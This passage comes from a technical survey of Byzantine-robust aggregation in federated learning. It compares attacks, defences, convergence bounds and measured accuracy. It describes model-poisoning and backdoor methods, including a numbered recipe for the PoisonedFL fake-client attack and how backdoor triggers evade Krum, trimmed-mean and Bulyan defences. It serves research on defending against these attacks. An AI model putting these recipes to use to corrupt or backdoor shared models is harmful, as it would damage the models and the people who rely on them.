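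Other worst-case results look better, though under easier conditions. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model that had already learned a great deal before federated training began, on three text-classification tasks under four attacks. With identically distributed data, the inner-product attack did the most damage on all three tasks, reducing accuracy from 92.9% to 91.6%, from 84.9% to 77.0% and from 95.6% to 88.5%. ALIE had almost no effect on two of them. The study reports similarly stable results when data differed across clients.

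*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (October 2026) reported training with Byzantine majorities of 60% to 70%, using a version of the Bant method that compresses updates to half their size. Bant weights clients by their effect on a trial function.

| Attack | Byzantine clients | Similar data | Dirichlet parameter 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.0% | 84.2% |
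| False labels | 60% | 86.2% | 74.2% |
| Reversed gradients | 60% | 87.8% | 75.3% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 70% | 82.7% | 66.9% |

No rule that relies only on the clients' messages can guarantee anything against such majorities. The table gives the best accuracy reached during each run, but an operator would need trustworthy test data to stop at that point. The table also omits ALIE, which was the most damaging attack for every mixed rule that Ergisi and colleagues tested on different data.

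### Backdoors

The attacks described so far lower the model's accuracy, which an operator with test data would notice. A backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs but makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears, such as a bright square in the corner of an image. Baruch and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by such a pattern with 12 Byzantine clients out of 51, keeping the malicious updates within a narrow range around the honest average. "Clean" is accuracy on ordinary images, and "backdoor" is the share of images with the pattern that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

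| Rule | MNIST, clean | CIFAR-10, clean | MNIST, backdoor | CIFAR-10, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Plain average | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

On MNIST, the robust rules lost less than one point of clean accuracy, but the backdoor still worked almost every time. Plain averaging resisted better because it diluted the malicious updates. But that advantage depended on the attack's settings. In another MNIST run with larger deviations, plain averaging kept 95.6% clean accuracy and the backdoor worked on every image.

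A bound on the honest loss cannot exclude a backdoor, because the honest clients' data do not contain the trigger. Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In honest data x₂ is always 0, so the honest loss does not depend on θ₂. A Byzantine client can send an update with an ordinary value for θ₁ and 0.5 for θ₂. If Krum selects this update in 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.1, θ₂ moves by 50. The change in θ₂ does not affect the honest loss or its gradient, so honest clients never push θ₂ back.

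In this toy model, the coordinate-wise median would block the attack because every honest client sends exactly 0 for θ₂. In a neural network, the parameters that respond to the trigger also respond to ordinary images, so honest clients send different values for them, and attackers can shift the median while staying within the honest range. The theorem holds in both cases because it concerns only the honest loss. Karimireddy and colleagues explicitly treat backdoors as a separate problem.

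### What a list of attacks can establish

Unlike a theorem, an experiment covers only the attacks and settings that the researchers chose. One successful attack shows that a defence can fail in a given setting, but failed attacks can't show that it is safe, however many there are. The lowest accuracy in a worst-case table is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

How tight that limit is depends on which attacks are tested. The early tests of Krum and the median used attacks that these defences happened to handle well. Centered clipping withstood ALIE and the inner-product attack, but an attack designed around its reference point later defeated it. Its successor uses a moving reference point, and until attackers who know how it works have tried to defeat it, results against existing attacks are likewise weak evidence of its resilience.

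*Blades* (2022), a benchmark suite, found that heterogeneity, privacy noise and momentum also strongly affect how well a defence works. Chance can matter as much. In the FEMNIST experiments with 100 clients, the mixed median's accuracy under the large inner-product attack averaged 59%, with a standard deviation of 37 points over three runs. According to *ByzFL* (2025), a software library that aims to standardise such tests, researchers often validate new defences only in narrow settings, with custom code and differing attackers.

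Experiments measure outcomes that the theorems leave out, such as accuracy on new data and the success rate of a backdoor. They can also reveal differences between defences that the theorems don't distinguish. For example, ProDiGy kept 46.7% accuracy and the mixed median kept 15.9%. But the 46.7% is only the lowest value among five attacks, and a sixth could lower it.

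## Training runs with weaker, more realistic attackers

In most of the experiments with hidden attackers, at least a fifth of the clients were Byzantine. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) asked how an attacker could gain control of so many. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones.

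### Plausible attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues considered attackers who want to lower a model's overall accuracy. They classified these attackers by whether they manipulate updates or only training data, whether they can see the current model, and whether they adapt during training. They found only two of the eight combinations practical. One attacker breaks into phones, sees the model whenever the server selects one of those phones, and rewrites the updates round by round. The other only plants false training data before training starts, without touching the federated-learning software. The other six combinations make little sense. For example, an attacker who has broken into a phone has no reason to stop at poisoning its data.

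One estimate is that an attacker can control at most 0.01% of clients for manipulated updates and 0.1% for poisoned data. With a billion clients, those limits are 100,000 and one million phones. At an estimated $25 per phone, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker must also evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app, and a team able to do that could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. The percentages come from surveys and discussions among practitioners, not from counts of actual attacks.

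### Large federations with few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated three federations at these percentages. Purchase is a set of shopping records that the model sorts into 100 kinds of customer. The table gives the accuracy under plain averaging.

| Dataset | Clients | Cohort | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
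| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(Elsewhere they give the FEMNIST losses as about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for manipulated updates, which does not match the table.)

Plain averaging seems to survive here because the server rarely selects a compromised client. At a share of 0.01%, it selects one in only two or three rounds of an average FEMNIST or CIFAR-10 run. When it did, Shejwalkar and colleagues scaled that client's update by a factor such as 10²⁰, and the model stopped learning. They reported the highest accuracy from any round, so the last column probably describes models from before the attack. An operator could identify those models only with clean test data. Larger cohorts also remove the protection. With 5,000 clients per round, their upper figure for production,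 the server would select at least one compromised client in 39% of rounds.

The CIFAR-10 simulation has 1,000 clients, so 0.01% of them would be a tenth of a client. The 0.01% figure therefore cannot come from a fixed set of compromised clients, which most theorems assume.

The evidence for defences that need little computation is stronger. Norm-bounding is centered clipping with a guess of zero, so the server shortens any update that exceeds a threshold and then averages. With norm-bounding, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one point at realistic percentages of compromised clients. In most settings, this also held with 1% of clients compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran their strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with norm-bounding fell by less than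 five points.

Norm-bounding is the only one of the three rules compared without a convergence guarantee. But when 10% of the clients manipulated their updates, it lost less accuracy than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST and about as much on CIFAR-10. It also needs no more computation than plain averaging.

An even simpler measure, limiting the number of false examples per attacker, worked against poisoned data. The attackers in the table trained on up to 50,000 false examples each, while an honest client has about 20 examples (FEMNIST) or 50 (CIFAR-10). When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited the false examples to 1,000 times the honest average, the losses on both datasets were negligible, even under plain averaging with 1% of the clients poisoned. The server can't see how much data a client has, so the client software has to enforce the limit, which is feasible against an attacker who controls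 only the data.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues reached similar conclusions with different attacks in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026). Many earlier tests place a fixed number of attackers in every cohort. When the server instead draws 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into the cohort. The study therefore used random sampling, between 1% and 10% malicious clients, and clients that differed in data, speed and connection quality. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unstable or visibly reduced the model's accuracy on its normal task, and their success depended much more on the dataset.

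### Fake clients, small federations and backdoors

The case for cheap defences depends on the attacker's share staying small. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argued that an attacker doesn't need to break into phones at all, because one laptop can imitate many phones with emulator software. Their attack, PoisonedFL, needs no knowledge of honest data or of the server's defence:

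1. Before training, the attacker picks a random plus or minus sign for each parameter.
2. In every round, all the fake clients push each parameter in the direction of its sign.
3. The attacker regularly checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If it hasn't, the defence is probably filtering out the fake updates, so the attacker makes them 30% smaller.

Older attacks often reversed direction between rounds, which undid part of the damage. Xie and colleagues found that in two of these attacks, more than 35% of the signs flipped from one round to the next late in training. PoisonedFL keeps the signs fixed, so small errors add up, as in the lower bound for rules without memory.

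The test had 1,200 honest and 240 fake clients, so 17% of the clients were fake. The table gives the accuracy without and with the attack.

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounding | 97.7% → 9.7% | 65.0% → 10.0% | 91.7% → 29.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.9% → 11.3% | 65.3% → 10.0% | 91.7% → 46.1% |
| MultiKrum | 97.9% → 24.7% | 65.3% → 10.0% | 88.9% → 26.4% |
| FLTrust | 96.6% → 11.4% | 65.2% → 11.2% | 78.6% → 32.7% |

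The best of seven older attacks had lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy on MNIST only to 88.7%. But a share of 17% is about 1,700 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for manipulated updates. The disagreement is therefore about whether a service can keep fake clients out. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* cites Facebook's removal of more than five billion fake accounts in 2019 as a reason to expect large-scale poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the same fact to argue that a provider with millions of fake clients should fix its device checks before it deploys federated learning.

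Other attacks work under tighter limits. *BadSampler* (2024) poisons training, and its tests stay within all the production ranges of Shejwalkar and colleagues. According to *XFED* (2026), successful attacks typically need about 20% of the clients. It proposes an attack in which the compromised clients never communicate with each other, which it considers a more realistic way to reach that share.

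In a federation as small as 20 banks, a single compromised bank is 5% of the clients, and the server selects it in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect in such federations, even under plain averaging. They did not test manipulated updates, because they considered it unlikely that anyone would compromise a professionally maintained system for long or that a member would risk breaching its contract. That reasoning applies only to deliberate attacks. Software bugs can also produce a ruinous update, and contracts do not prevent them.

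They also exclude backdoors, which need far fewer malicious clients than attacks on overall accuracy. They cite earlier work in which one attacker made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify a chosen example every time.

### False labels and the plain average

A client that follows the protocol but trains on false labels can do only limited damage to a classifier. The classifier turns its scores into probabilities, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the label names it. This value always lies between −1 and 1. For example, if a spam filter gives a spam message a 90% probability of being spam, the gradient for the spam score is −0.1 with the correct label and 0.9 with the false one.

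Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, turned this into a theorem. They assume that a poisoned client's exact gradient is never further than A from the honest average. If a share δ of the clients is poisoned, the plain average of all the gradients is then off by at most δA. With client momentum to suppress noise, the squared gradient has an error floor of order

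δ²A²

This holds for any δ below 1, so even a poisoned majority does not invalidate the guarantee.

For a robust rule, the floor depends instead on ξ, the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average. For a simple classifier, Peng and colleagues proved that A is at most of the same order as ξ if each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has and all clients' inputs are of similar size. The table gives the floors for that case as multiples of ξ², setting A equal to ξ and omitting constants. The FABA rule repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average.

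| Rule | Error floor | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 | 4 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.02 | 9 | no guarantee |
| Centered clipping | δ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

No method that treats all clients alike can guarantee better than the order δ²·min(A², ξ²), so the plain average is as good as possible here. The table alone does not prove that the robust rules do worse, because their entries are upper limits. (The proven limit for the trimmed mean also contains a factor of up to the number of honest clients, which the table omits.)

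A robust rule can do worse than plain averaging, as in an example where ten clients each hold images of one digit and the client with the nines labels them as zeros. The untrained model gives every digit a probability of 10%. For the score of the digit 5, the client with the fives sends a gradient of −0.9 and the other nine clients send 0.1. The average over the honest clients is −0.011, and the plain average of all ten is 0. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, so it discards the only client that has any fives and returns 0.1. The same happens for every digit from 1 to 8. Over all ten scores, the squared error from the honest average is 0.099 for the trimmed mean and 0.009 for the plain average. The poisoned client affects the plain average, mostly through the score for 0, but the trimmed mean does more harm by discarding the values that eight honest clients send for their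 own digits.

Peng and colleagues used this split on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one poisoned client out of ten. They measured A and ξ during training and found them close, as the theorem requires. Under attack, plain averaging was the most accurate rule for all three models they trained, although every rule did worse than plain averaging without an attack. The trimmed mean failed on the two neural networks.

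The result reverses when clients hold similar data. For the simplest classifier on MNIST, plain averaging was then clearly worse than all the robust rules. Peng and colleagues also varied the Dirichlet parameter from 5 to 0.01. Plain averaging was best at 0.01 however many of the poisoned client's labels were false, and at 0.03 unless all of them were. At larger values, robust rules gradually overtook it. Most studies use 0.1 to represent very different data, and the splits at 0.01 and 0.03 are much more uneven than that.

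Plain averaging also did best against the small shifts in the *A Little Is Enough* attack, because the honest clients diluted them. In both cases, averaging did well only because the attacker sent updates of ordinary size.

### Poisoned data as a substitute for arbitrary updates

The limit on false labels disappears if the model predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose a hospital model currently predicts that a patient will stay 3 days. A true label of 2 days gives a gradient of 1, and a mistyped label of 4,000 days gives −3,997.

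*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* proves a general version of this observation for personalized federated learning, where each client has its own model and a penalty ties it to the shared one. If the losses are convex and clients with enough data end up with the models they prefer, then for any gradient attack that converges, some poisoned data would produce almost the same final model. The proof first shows that some local model would produce the attacker's final gradient, then that a client will learn this model from enough examples labelled by it. In linear regression, one example is enough, but its values grow with the number of clients and an outlier check could catch it.

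A test on MNIST had one attacker and ten honest clients with 6,000 images each. The attacker tried to make the model label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack worked with only 2,000 poisoned examples because the penalty was the squared distance between models, which puts no limit on a client's influence on the shared model. The gradient version of the attack failed when the penalty was the unsquared distance, which caps each client's influence, as RSA does. The theorem does not cover deep networks as a whole, because different parameters can produce the same network, but it does apply if only the last layer is trained.

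Peng and colleagues exclude such attacks by assuming that poisoned clients change only labels and that their gradients stay within A. An attacker who can choose the inputs, or a regression task with unbounded labels, violates that assumption.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, then asked whether protection against arbitrary updates is overkill if attackers can only poison data. They considered smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ. If f clients hold arbitrary data, no method of the usual kind can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

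(f/n)·G²/μ

The trimmed mean with client momentum achieves this order even against arbitrary updates. The Byzantine clients in the earlier example of two indistinguishable federations also only needed to choose their data.

This looks less favourable than the δ² of Peng and colleagues only because the two results use different measures of heterogeneity. Suppose a share δ of the honest clients lies at distance ξ from the honest average and the rest are close to it. Then G² is about δξ², and (f/n)·G² is about δ²ξ², so the orders agree. In the worst federation, a robust rule therefore loses nothing important by also guarding against arbitrary updates. It can still lose something in a particular federation with false labels, as the example of the ten digits shows.

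Farhadkhani and colleagues also compared two ways of corrupting the same amount of data. If an attacker poisons all the data of 10% of clients, the error is of order 0.1·G²/μ. If the attacker poisons 10% of every client's examples, the error is of order 0.1·σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance between examples within one client. When data varies more between clients than within them, fully poisoning a few clients does more harm than poisoning a few examples from every client.

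### Performance on new data

All of these bounds concern the loss on the honest clients' training data. The generalization error is the difference between that loss and the expected loss on new data from the same sources. A model that memorizes its training examples has a low training loss and a large generalization error.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studied generalization error through uniform stability, which measures how much the loss on any possible example can change when one example of one honest client is replaced and the model is retrained. If that loss changes by at most ε on average, the average generalization error is also at most ε, because a model that barely depends on any one training example cannot have memorized it.

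Robust rules can be unstable because they choose among clients. Boudou and colleagues analysed a rule that averages the group of n − f gradients whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Suppose three clients send 0, −1 and 0.99, and f is 1. The closest pair is 0 and 0.99, so the rule returns 0.495. If one of the first client's ten examples changes so that the client sends −0.1, the closest pair becomes −0.1 and −1, and the rule returns −0.55, which reverses the direction of training.

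For convex losses with gradients no longer than C, training for T rounds with step size γ on s examples per client is stable up to

2γC²T·(f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)·s))

if f clients have poisoned data. The second term is the ordinary effect of one example and shrinks as clients collect more data. The first term does not. With 15 clients, one of them poisoned, and 1,000 examples each, the first term is 0.07 and the second 0.00007. Boudou and colleagues proved that the order of this bound cannot be improved for their rule.

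Arbitrary updates are worse. For f of at least n/3, the first term becomes at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)).

| Byzantine or poisoned clients out of 15 | f/(n − f), poisoned data | √(f/(n − 2f)), arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.6 |

A poisoned client fixes its data before training, and its gradients still come from a smooth loss, whereas a Byzantine client can watch the other updates, notice that one example has changed, and switch to a different attack. The bounds on training loss do not reflect this difference because they depend only on the distance between the server's output and the honest average, which both kinds of client can make equally large.

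In a numerical check with 15 clients, a Byzantine attack produced a larger generalization error than the worst-case data poisoning for every number of malicious clients from 1 to 7. When fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, nobody has proved whether the gap is more than a constant factor. The check used the problem constructed for the proof, with one example per client and a linear loss, so it confirms the theory but doesn't show how large the effect is in a neural network.

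Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, with which a client can prove that its update follows from data it committed to in advance, without revealing the data. A Byzantine client could then attack only by poisoning its data. If the proofs also kept a classifier's inputs within a fixed range, the assumption of Peng and colleagues would be guaranteed to hold.

### The cost of preparing for a stronger attacker

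A robust rule can lower accuracy in any run, but it helps only in runs with a strong attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the loss on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attacker. Plain averaging, norm-bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, the coordinate-wise median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%.

An operator can use these figures to estimate how likely an attack must be before a defence improves average accuracy. Suppose an attack reduces plain averaging to 10% accuracy, which is chance, and, generously, that the defence loses no accuracy under attack. The median is 2.4 points less accurate than plain averaging without an attack and 74.2 points more accurate with one, so it improves average accuracy if more than about 3% of runs face such an attack. Krum is 39.7 points less accurate without an attack and 36.9 points more accurate with one, so more than half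 of runs would have to be attacked for it to improve average accuracy.

The harm also falls mainly on honest clients with unusual data. In content moderation, these clients may belong to a minority that disagrees with the majority about which words are abusive.

Norm-bounding avoids most of this drawback, since it returns the plain average when nobody attacks, provided its threshold is above the length of every honest update. Unlike plain averaging, it also limits the damage from a software bug. It failed in the PoisonedFL test, where 17% of clients were fake, but MultiKrum and the trimmed mean also failed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, despite their convergence proofs.

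## Comparing the predicted error with the measured error

A convergence proof can help an operator choose between aggregation rules only if its bound is reasonably close to the actual error. Checking this requires computing the bound's numerical value, and the few studies that have done so mostly used small models.

### The size of the constants

If a server could pick an honest client at random and copy its update, its expected squared error would equal the spread of the honest updates, which corresponds to κ = 1. A rule with a proven coefficient above 1 therefore has a weaker guarantee than copying a single honest client.

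The theorem on centered clipping is far above this level. Karimireddy and colleagues measured disagreement by ρ², a limit on the expected squared distance between two honest updates, which is about twice the spread. After enough clipping passes, their theorem allows a squared error of

4000·(f/n)·ρ²

The predicted error is 400ρ² when 10% of clients are Byzantine, the largest share the guarantee covers. Copying one honest client gives an error of about ρ²/2, which is about 800 times smaller. The two errors are equal only if one client in 8,000 is Byzantine.

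Yet centered clipping did best in almost all of their CIFAR-10 experiments, with 20% or 44% Byzantine clients. The constant is large mainly because of how the proof works. If every honest update were shorter than ρ and the server clipped everything to length ρ, the Byzantine clients could shift the average by only about (f/n)·ρ, which is a squared error of 0.01ρ² when 10% of clients are Byzantine. The full proof also has to cover honest updates far from the centre and a centre that the server doesn't know. For the same rule and 10% Byzantine clients, the later proof in the 2026 paper on the truncated-quadratic loss gives κ = 1, an error of about 0.5ρ², but only with a radius that the server cannot calculate.

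Client momentum also reduces ρ². With identically distributed data and β = 0.99, the noise variance falls by a factor of 199, so an error of 400 times the new ρ² is about twice the old ρ².

The constant matters more when the bound is used to predict how long training takes. For 20 clients, two of them Byzantine, the largest term in the convergence bound for momentum with centered clipping is at least 11,000·σ²/√T after T rounds. This term takes more than 120 million rounds to fall below σ², the noise variance of a single client's gradient. The CIFAR-10 runs in the paper that proves the bound lasted about 6,000 rounds.

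Other proofs have smaller constants, but they are still large. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove a momentum theorem with an error floor of 36κG², nine times the floor for exact gradients. They tested the trimmed mean after nearest-neighbour mixing with four Byzantine clients out of 17. The proven κ for this setup is 11.9, which gives a floor of about 430G², but the model still reached 79% accuracy on MNIST under the worst of five attacks.

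Some of this looseness comes from κ. Bareilles and colleagues showed that the published values of κ, including some that researchers had described as tight, are only upper bounds on a rule's exact value. The table gives these bounds for 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine.

| Rule | Earlier upper limit | New upper limit | New lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.75 | 6.56 | 1.20 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 90 gradients | none | 2.62 | 0.50 |
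| Any rule | – | – | 0.125 |

The lower limit on MultiKrum's error comes from an example in which ten clients send −1, eighty send 0 and ten send a value just below 1. The clients at −1 have the highest scores by a tiny margin, so the server drops them and returns 0.11. If the clients at −1 were honest and those near 1 were Byzantine, the honest average would be −0.11 and the squared error would be 0.049, half the honest clients' variance of 0.099.

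These limits do not prove that MultiKrum has a smaller coefficient than Krum, because the two ranges overlap. MultiKrum's upper limit also equals Krum's when the server averages fewer than 39 of the 100 gradients. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and of the coordinate-wise and geometric medians.

### Estimating G and B

Better constants would not help if the assumptions behind them were false. The two-client regression problem violates the fixed limit G² on the spread, because its spread is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed limit when θ is large enough.

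In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues tried to measure the constants for a real task. They trained logistic regression on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine clients. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They trained without attackers to find the best model.
2. They set every parameter of a second model to 10,000 and took 101 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two models.
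3. At each point, they measured the spread of the honest gradients and the squared length of their average.
4. For the fixed limit, they set G² to the largest spread they found.
5. For (G, B)-dissimilarity, they tried 100 values of B². For each one they took the smallest G² that satisfied the assumption at all 101 points, and they kept the pair with the lowest error floor.

The two-client problem shows why the results can differ so much. Suppose a federation has five honest clients of each kind and one Byzantine client. On a line from θ = 10,000 to θ = 0, the largest spread is 25 million, and the best possible floor under the fixed limit is a ninth of that, about 2.8 million. With B² = 1, G² and the floor are both zero. On MNIST, Allouah and colleagues also found the bound from the fixed limit far larger than the bound that includes B², and they called it vacuous for practical purposes.

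The estimates are optimistic because the honest gradients may disagree more off the line, which would make the true constants larger. The procedure also considers only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f, where the breakdown point equals the actual Byzantine share. It therefore nearly always produces a finite bound, even for federations where training fails, and cannot be used to detect that the guarantee no longer applies.

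### The measured breakdown at a quarter

Allouah and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same split to see where robust training stops working. The Byzantine clients reversed their gradients, and the server applied nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. With all four rules, training consistently failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. Three Byzantine clients out of 13 are 23%, and four out of 14 are 29%. (Their description of the set-up puts the failure even before a quarter.)

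The older theory, with a breakdown point of one half, did not predict this failure. The newer breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²), equals one quarter if B² is 2. But nobody measured B² independently here, and any value between about 1.5 and 2.3 would put the breakdown between three and four clients. The theorem also does not imply that this federation had to fail.

The guarantee for the tested rules ends much earlier. With three Byzantine clients out of 13, the proven coefficient of the mixed trimmed mean is 11.2, so the convergence theorem applies only if B² is below 0.09. Training still worked far beyond the limit of this rule's proof, but it failed well before half the clients were Byzantine.

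The data split is another possible explanation. As in the earlier example with ten digits, a server that guards against four attackers may ignore four honest clients and therefore their four digits. The breakdown might have come closer to one half with a milder split, or with fewer attackers if they had used a stronger attack than reversed gradients.

### A regression task with known constants

For linear regression, L and μ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the data, and a formula gives the best model. This let Allouah and colleagues compare a bound directly with measured errors. They gave each honest client one data point from *mg*, a small public regression dataset, and had the server use the mixed trimmed mean.

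In a first test, with seven honest and three Byzantine clients, robust training succeeded although no theorem based on a fixed G² covers regression. The main test had 20 honest clients and between one and 19 Byzantine ones, which ran four attacks. The bound they checked is

excess honest loss ≤ (3κ/μ)·(average squared length of the honest gradients at the best model) + (a term that shrinks exponentially)

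The bound predicted the measured loss reliably when few clients were Byzantine. The predicted and measured error curves had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale. When more than a quarter of clients were Byzantine, the bound was uninformative, which Allouah and colleagues attributed to the proof. They regarded the bound as meaningful only up to a constant factor.

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because they set κ to the largest ratio of squared error to spread that occurred in any round under any of the four attacks, instead of using the proven κ. The test therefore checks the step from aggregation error to final loss, but not the step that is supposed to predict the aggregation error.

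The bound would not have applied with proven coefficients. It requires κ·(3L_max/μ − 1) ≤ 1, where L_max is the largest smoothness constant of any honest client. L_max is at least μ, so κ must be at most 0.5. The proven coefficient of the mixed trimmed mean is 0.53 with one Byzantine client out of 21. With seven out of 27 (26%), even the best possible rule has a coefficient of 7/13, or 0.54.

### Deriving heterogeneity from the data

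Two papers from September 2026 calculate heterogeneity from a model of the clients' data instead of assuming values for G and B. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* starts with linear regression in which each honest client has its own true parameters.

Suppose two clients have one parameter each, with true values of 1 and 3, and the average squared input is 1 for both. Their exact gradients are 2(θ − 1) and 2(θ − 3), which differ by 4 whatever θ is, so the spread is constant and B is zero. On a small batch, though, the average squared input might be 1.1 for one client and 0.9 for the other. The gradients are then 2.2(θ − 1) and 1.8(θ − 3), which differ by 0.4θ + 3.2, or about 43 at θ = 100.

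In this setting B² therefore measures sampling error, and the paper proves that it falls in proportion to 1/(batch size). G² consists of a noise term, which also shrinks as the batch grows, and the average squared distance between the clients' true parameters. The condition κB² < 1 becomes a minimum batch size, so any rule with a finite κ meets it if the clients use large enough batches.

The minimum number of examples per client in each round is at least proportional to (R² + 1)², where R is the greatest length of an input vector. The paper's assumptions imply that R² is at least the number of entries in the vector. For images of 784 pixels, this gives more than 600,000 examples per client in every round, before multiplying by a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. Each client must also draw fresh examples in every round, whereas real clients reuse the data they have.

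The result for linear regression also excludes the two-client problem that discredited the fixed G², because the paper assumes that all clients' inputs have the same average square and are uncorrelated. In that problem, one client's input is always 1 and the other's is always 0, so B² stays at 1 however large the batches are. The paper suggests rescaling the inputs in other cases, but that would not help here because an input that is always 0 stays 0 when rescaled.

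A second theorem extends the result to nonlinear regression, including some neural networks. It assumes that the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds, that the predictions change with the parameters at a limited rate, and that the inputs have the same distribution at every client. Hospitals may differ in how symptoms relate to outcomes, but not in the kinds of patients they treat. The minimum batch size grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The theorems do not cover local steps or client sampling.

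In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), clients share only part of the model. Each client fits its own final layer, called a head, and the server robustly combines updates to the other layers, the shared representation. If the representation is right, every honest client's head can fit its data apart from label noise, so the honest gradients for the representation agree because they are all close to zero.

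Toso and colleagues proved that heterogeneity falls as the representation improves. The remaining error shrinks with more rounds and more data per client, and it has no permanent term for differences between clients. For this to hold, one representation must suit every honest client, training must start close to it and stay close, and κ must be below a threshold that depends on the problem.

They tested the idea on image classifiers with 50 honest and five Byzantine clients per round. Under the Mimic attack, in which the Byzantine clients all copy one honest client, adding personal heads raised accuracy with mixing and Krum from 46.4% for one common model to 88.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 70.3% to 92.4% on FEMNIST. The CIFAR-10 comparison favours personal heads, since each client held two of the ten classes and its head only had to distinguish those two. On a regression task with exam scores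 from 139 schools, where personal heads have no such advantage, the error fell by 3.5% to 17.7%. These results fit the theory but do not test it directly, because they measure accuracy and prediction error, not the heterogeneity that the theorem bounds.

### Smoothness and noise in neural networks

Even a tiny network can violate the other two standard assumptions. Consider a model with two layers of one parameter each, which predicts a·b·x. If it is trained on the single example x = 1 with the label 1, the loss is (ab − 1)²/2, and its curvature in the direction of a is b². Since b can be arbitrarily large, no fixed L bounds the curvature everywhere. If the label is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the variance of the gradient for a is also b², so no fixed σ² bounds it either.

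The assumptions may still hold in the region that training visits. Toso and colleagues assume smoothness in the shared parameters only near the best representation. This is more plausible, but they must then also assume that the model never leaves that region.

The momentum theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* sets the momentum parameter β by β² = 1 − 24γL, where γ is the step size and L is the smoothness constant of the loss. The MNIST runs used β = 0.9 and an initial step size of 0.75, so the theorem covers them only if L is about 0.01. For the CIFAR-10 runs, which used a step size of 0.25, L would have to be about 0.03. If L were 0.01, the squared gradient norm of an untrained ten-way classifier could be at most about 0.05, which is very small. The steps were almost certainly much longer than the theorem permits, but the mixed rules still trained well in most of these runs.

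Karimireddy and colleagues advised more caution when using median-type rules for language tasks than for large-batch image recognition, based on measurements of gradient noise from 2019. Those measurements also suggest that a fixed σ² is a reasonable approximation for the image classifiers in most tests of robust rules, but a more doubtful one for next-word prediction on phone keyboards.

### Whether κ ranks the rules correctly

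An operator could ignore the absolute size of the bounds and pick the rule with the smallest κ. We can use the MNIST experiments in *Fixing by Mixing* to test this approach. They had 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The table compares the proven coefficients for this case with the lowest accuracy across five attacks, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Proven κ | Worst accuracy | Proven κ after mixing | Worst accuracy after mixing |
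|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 27.5% | 11.9 | 79.0% |
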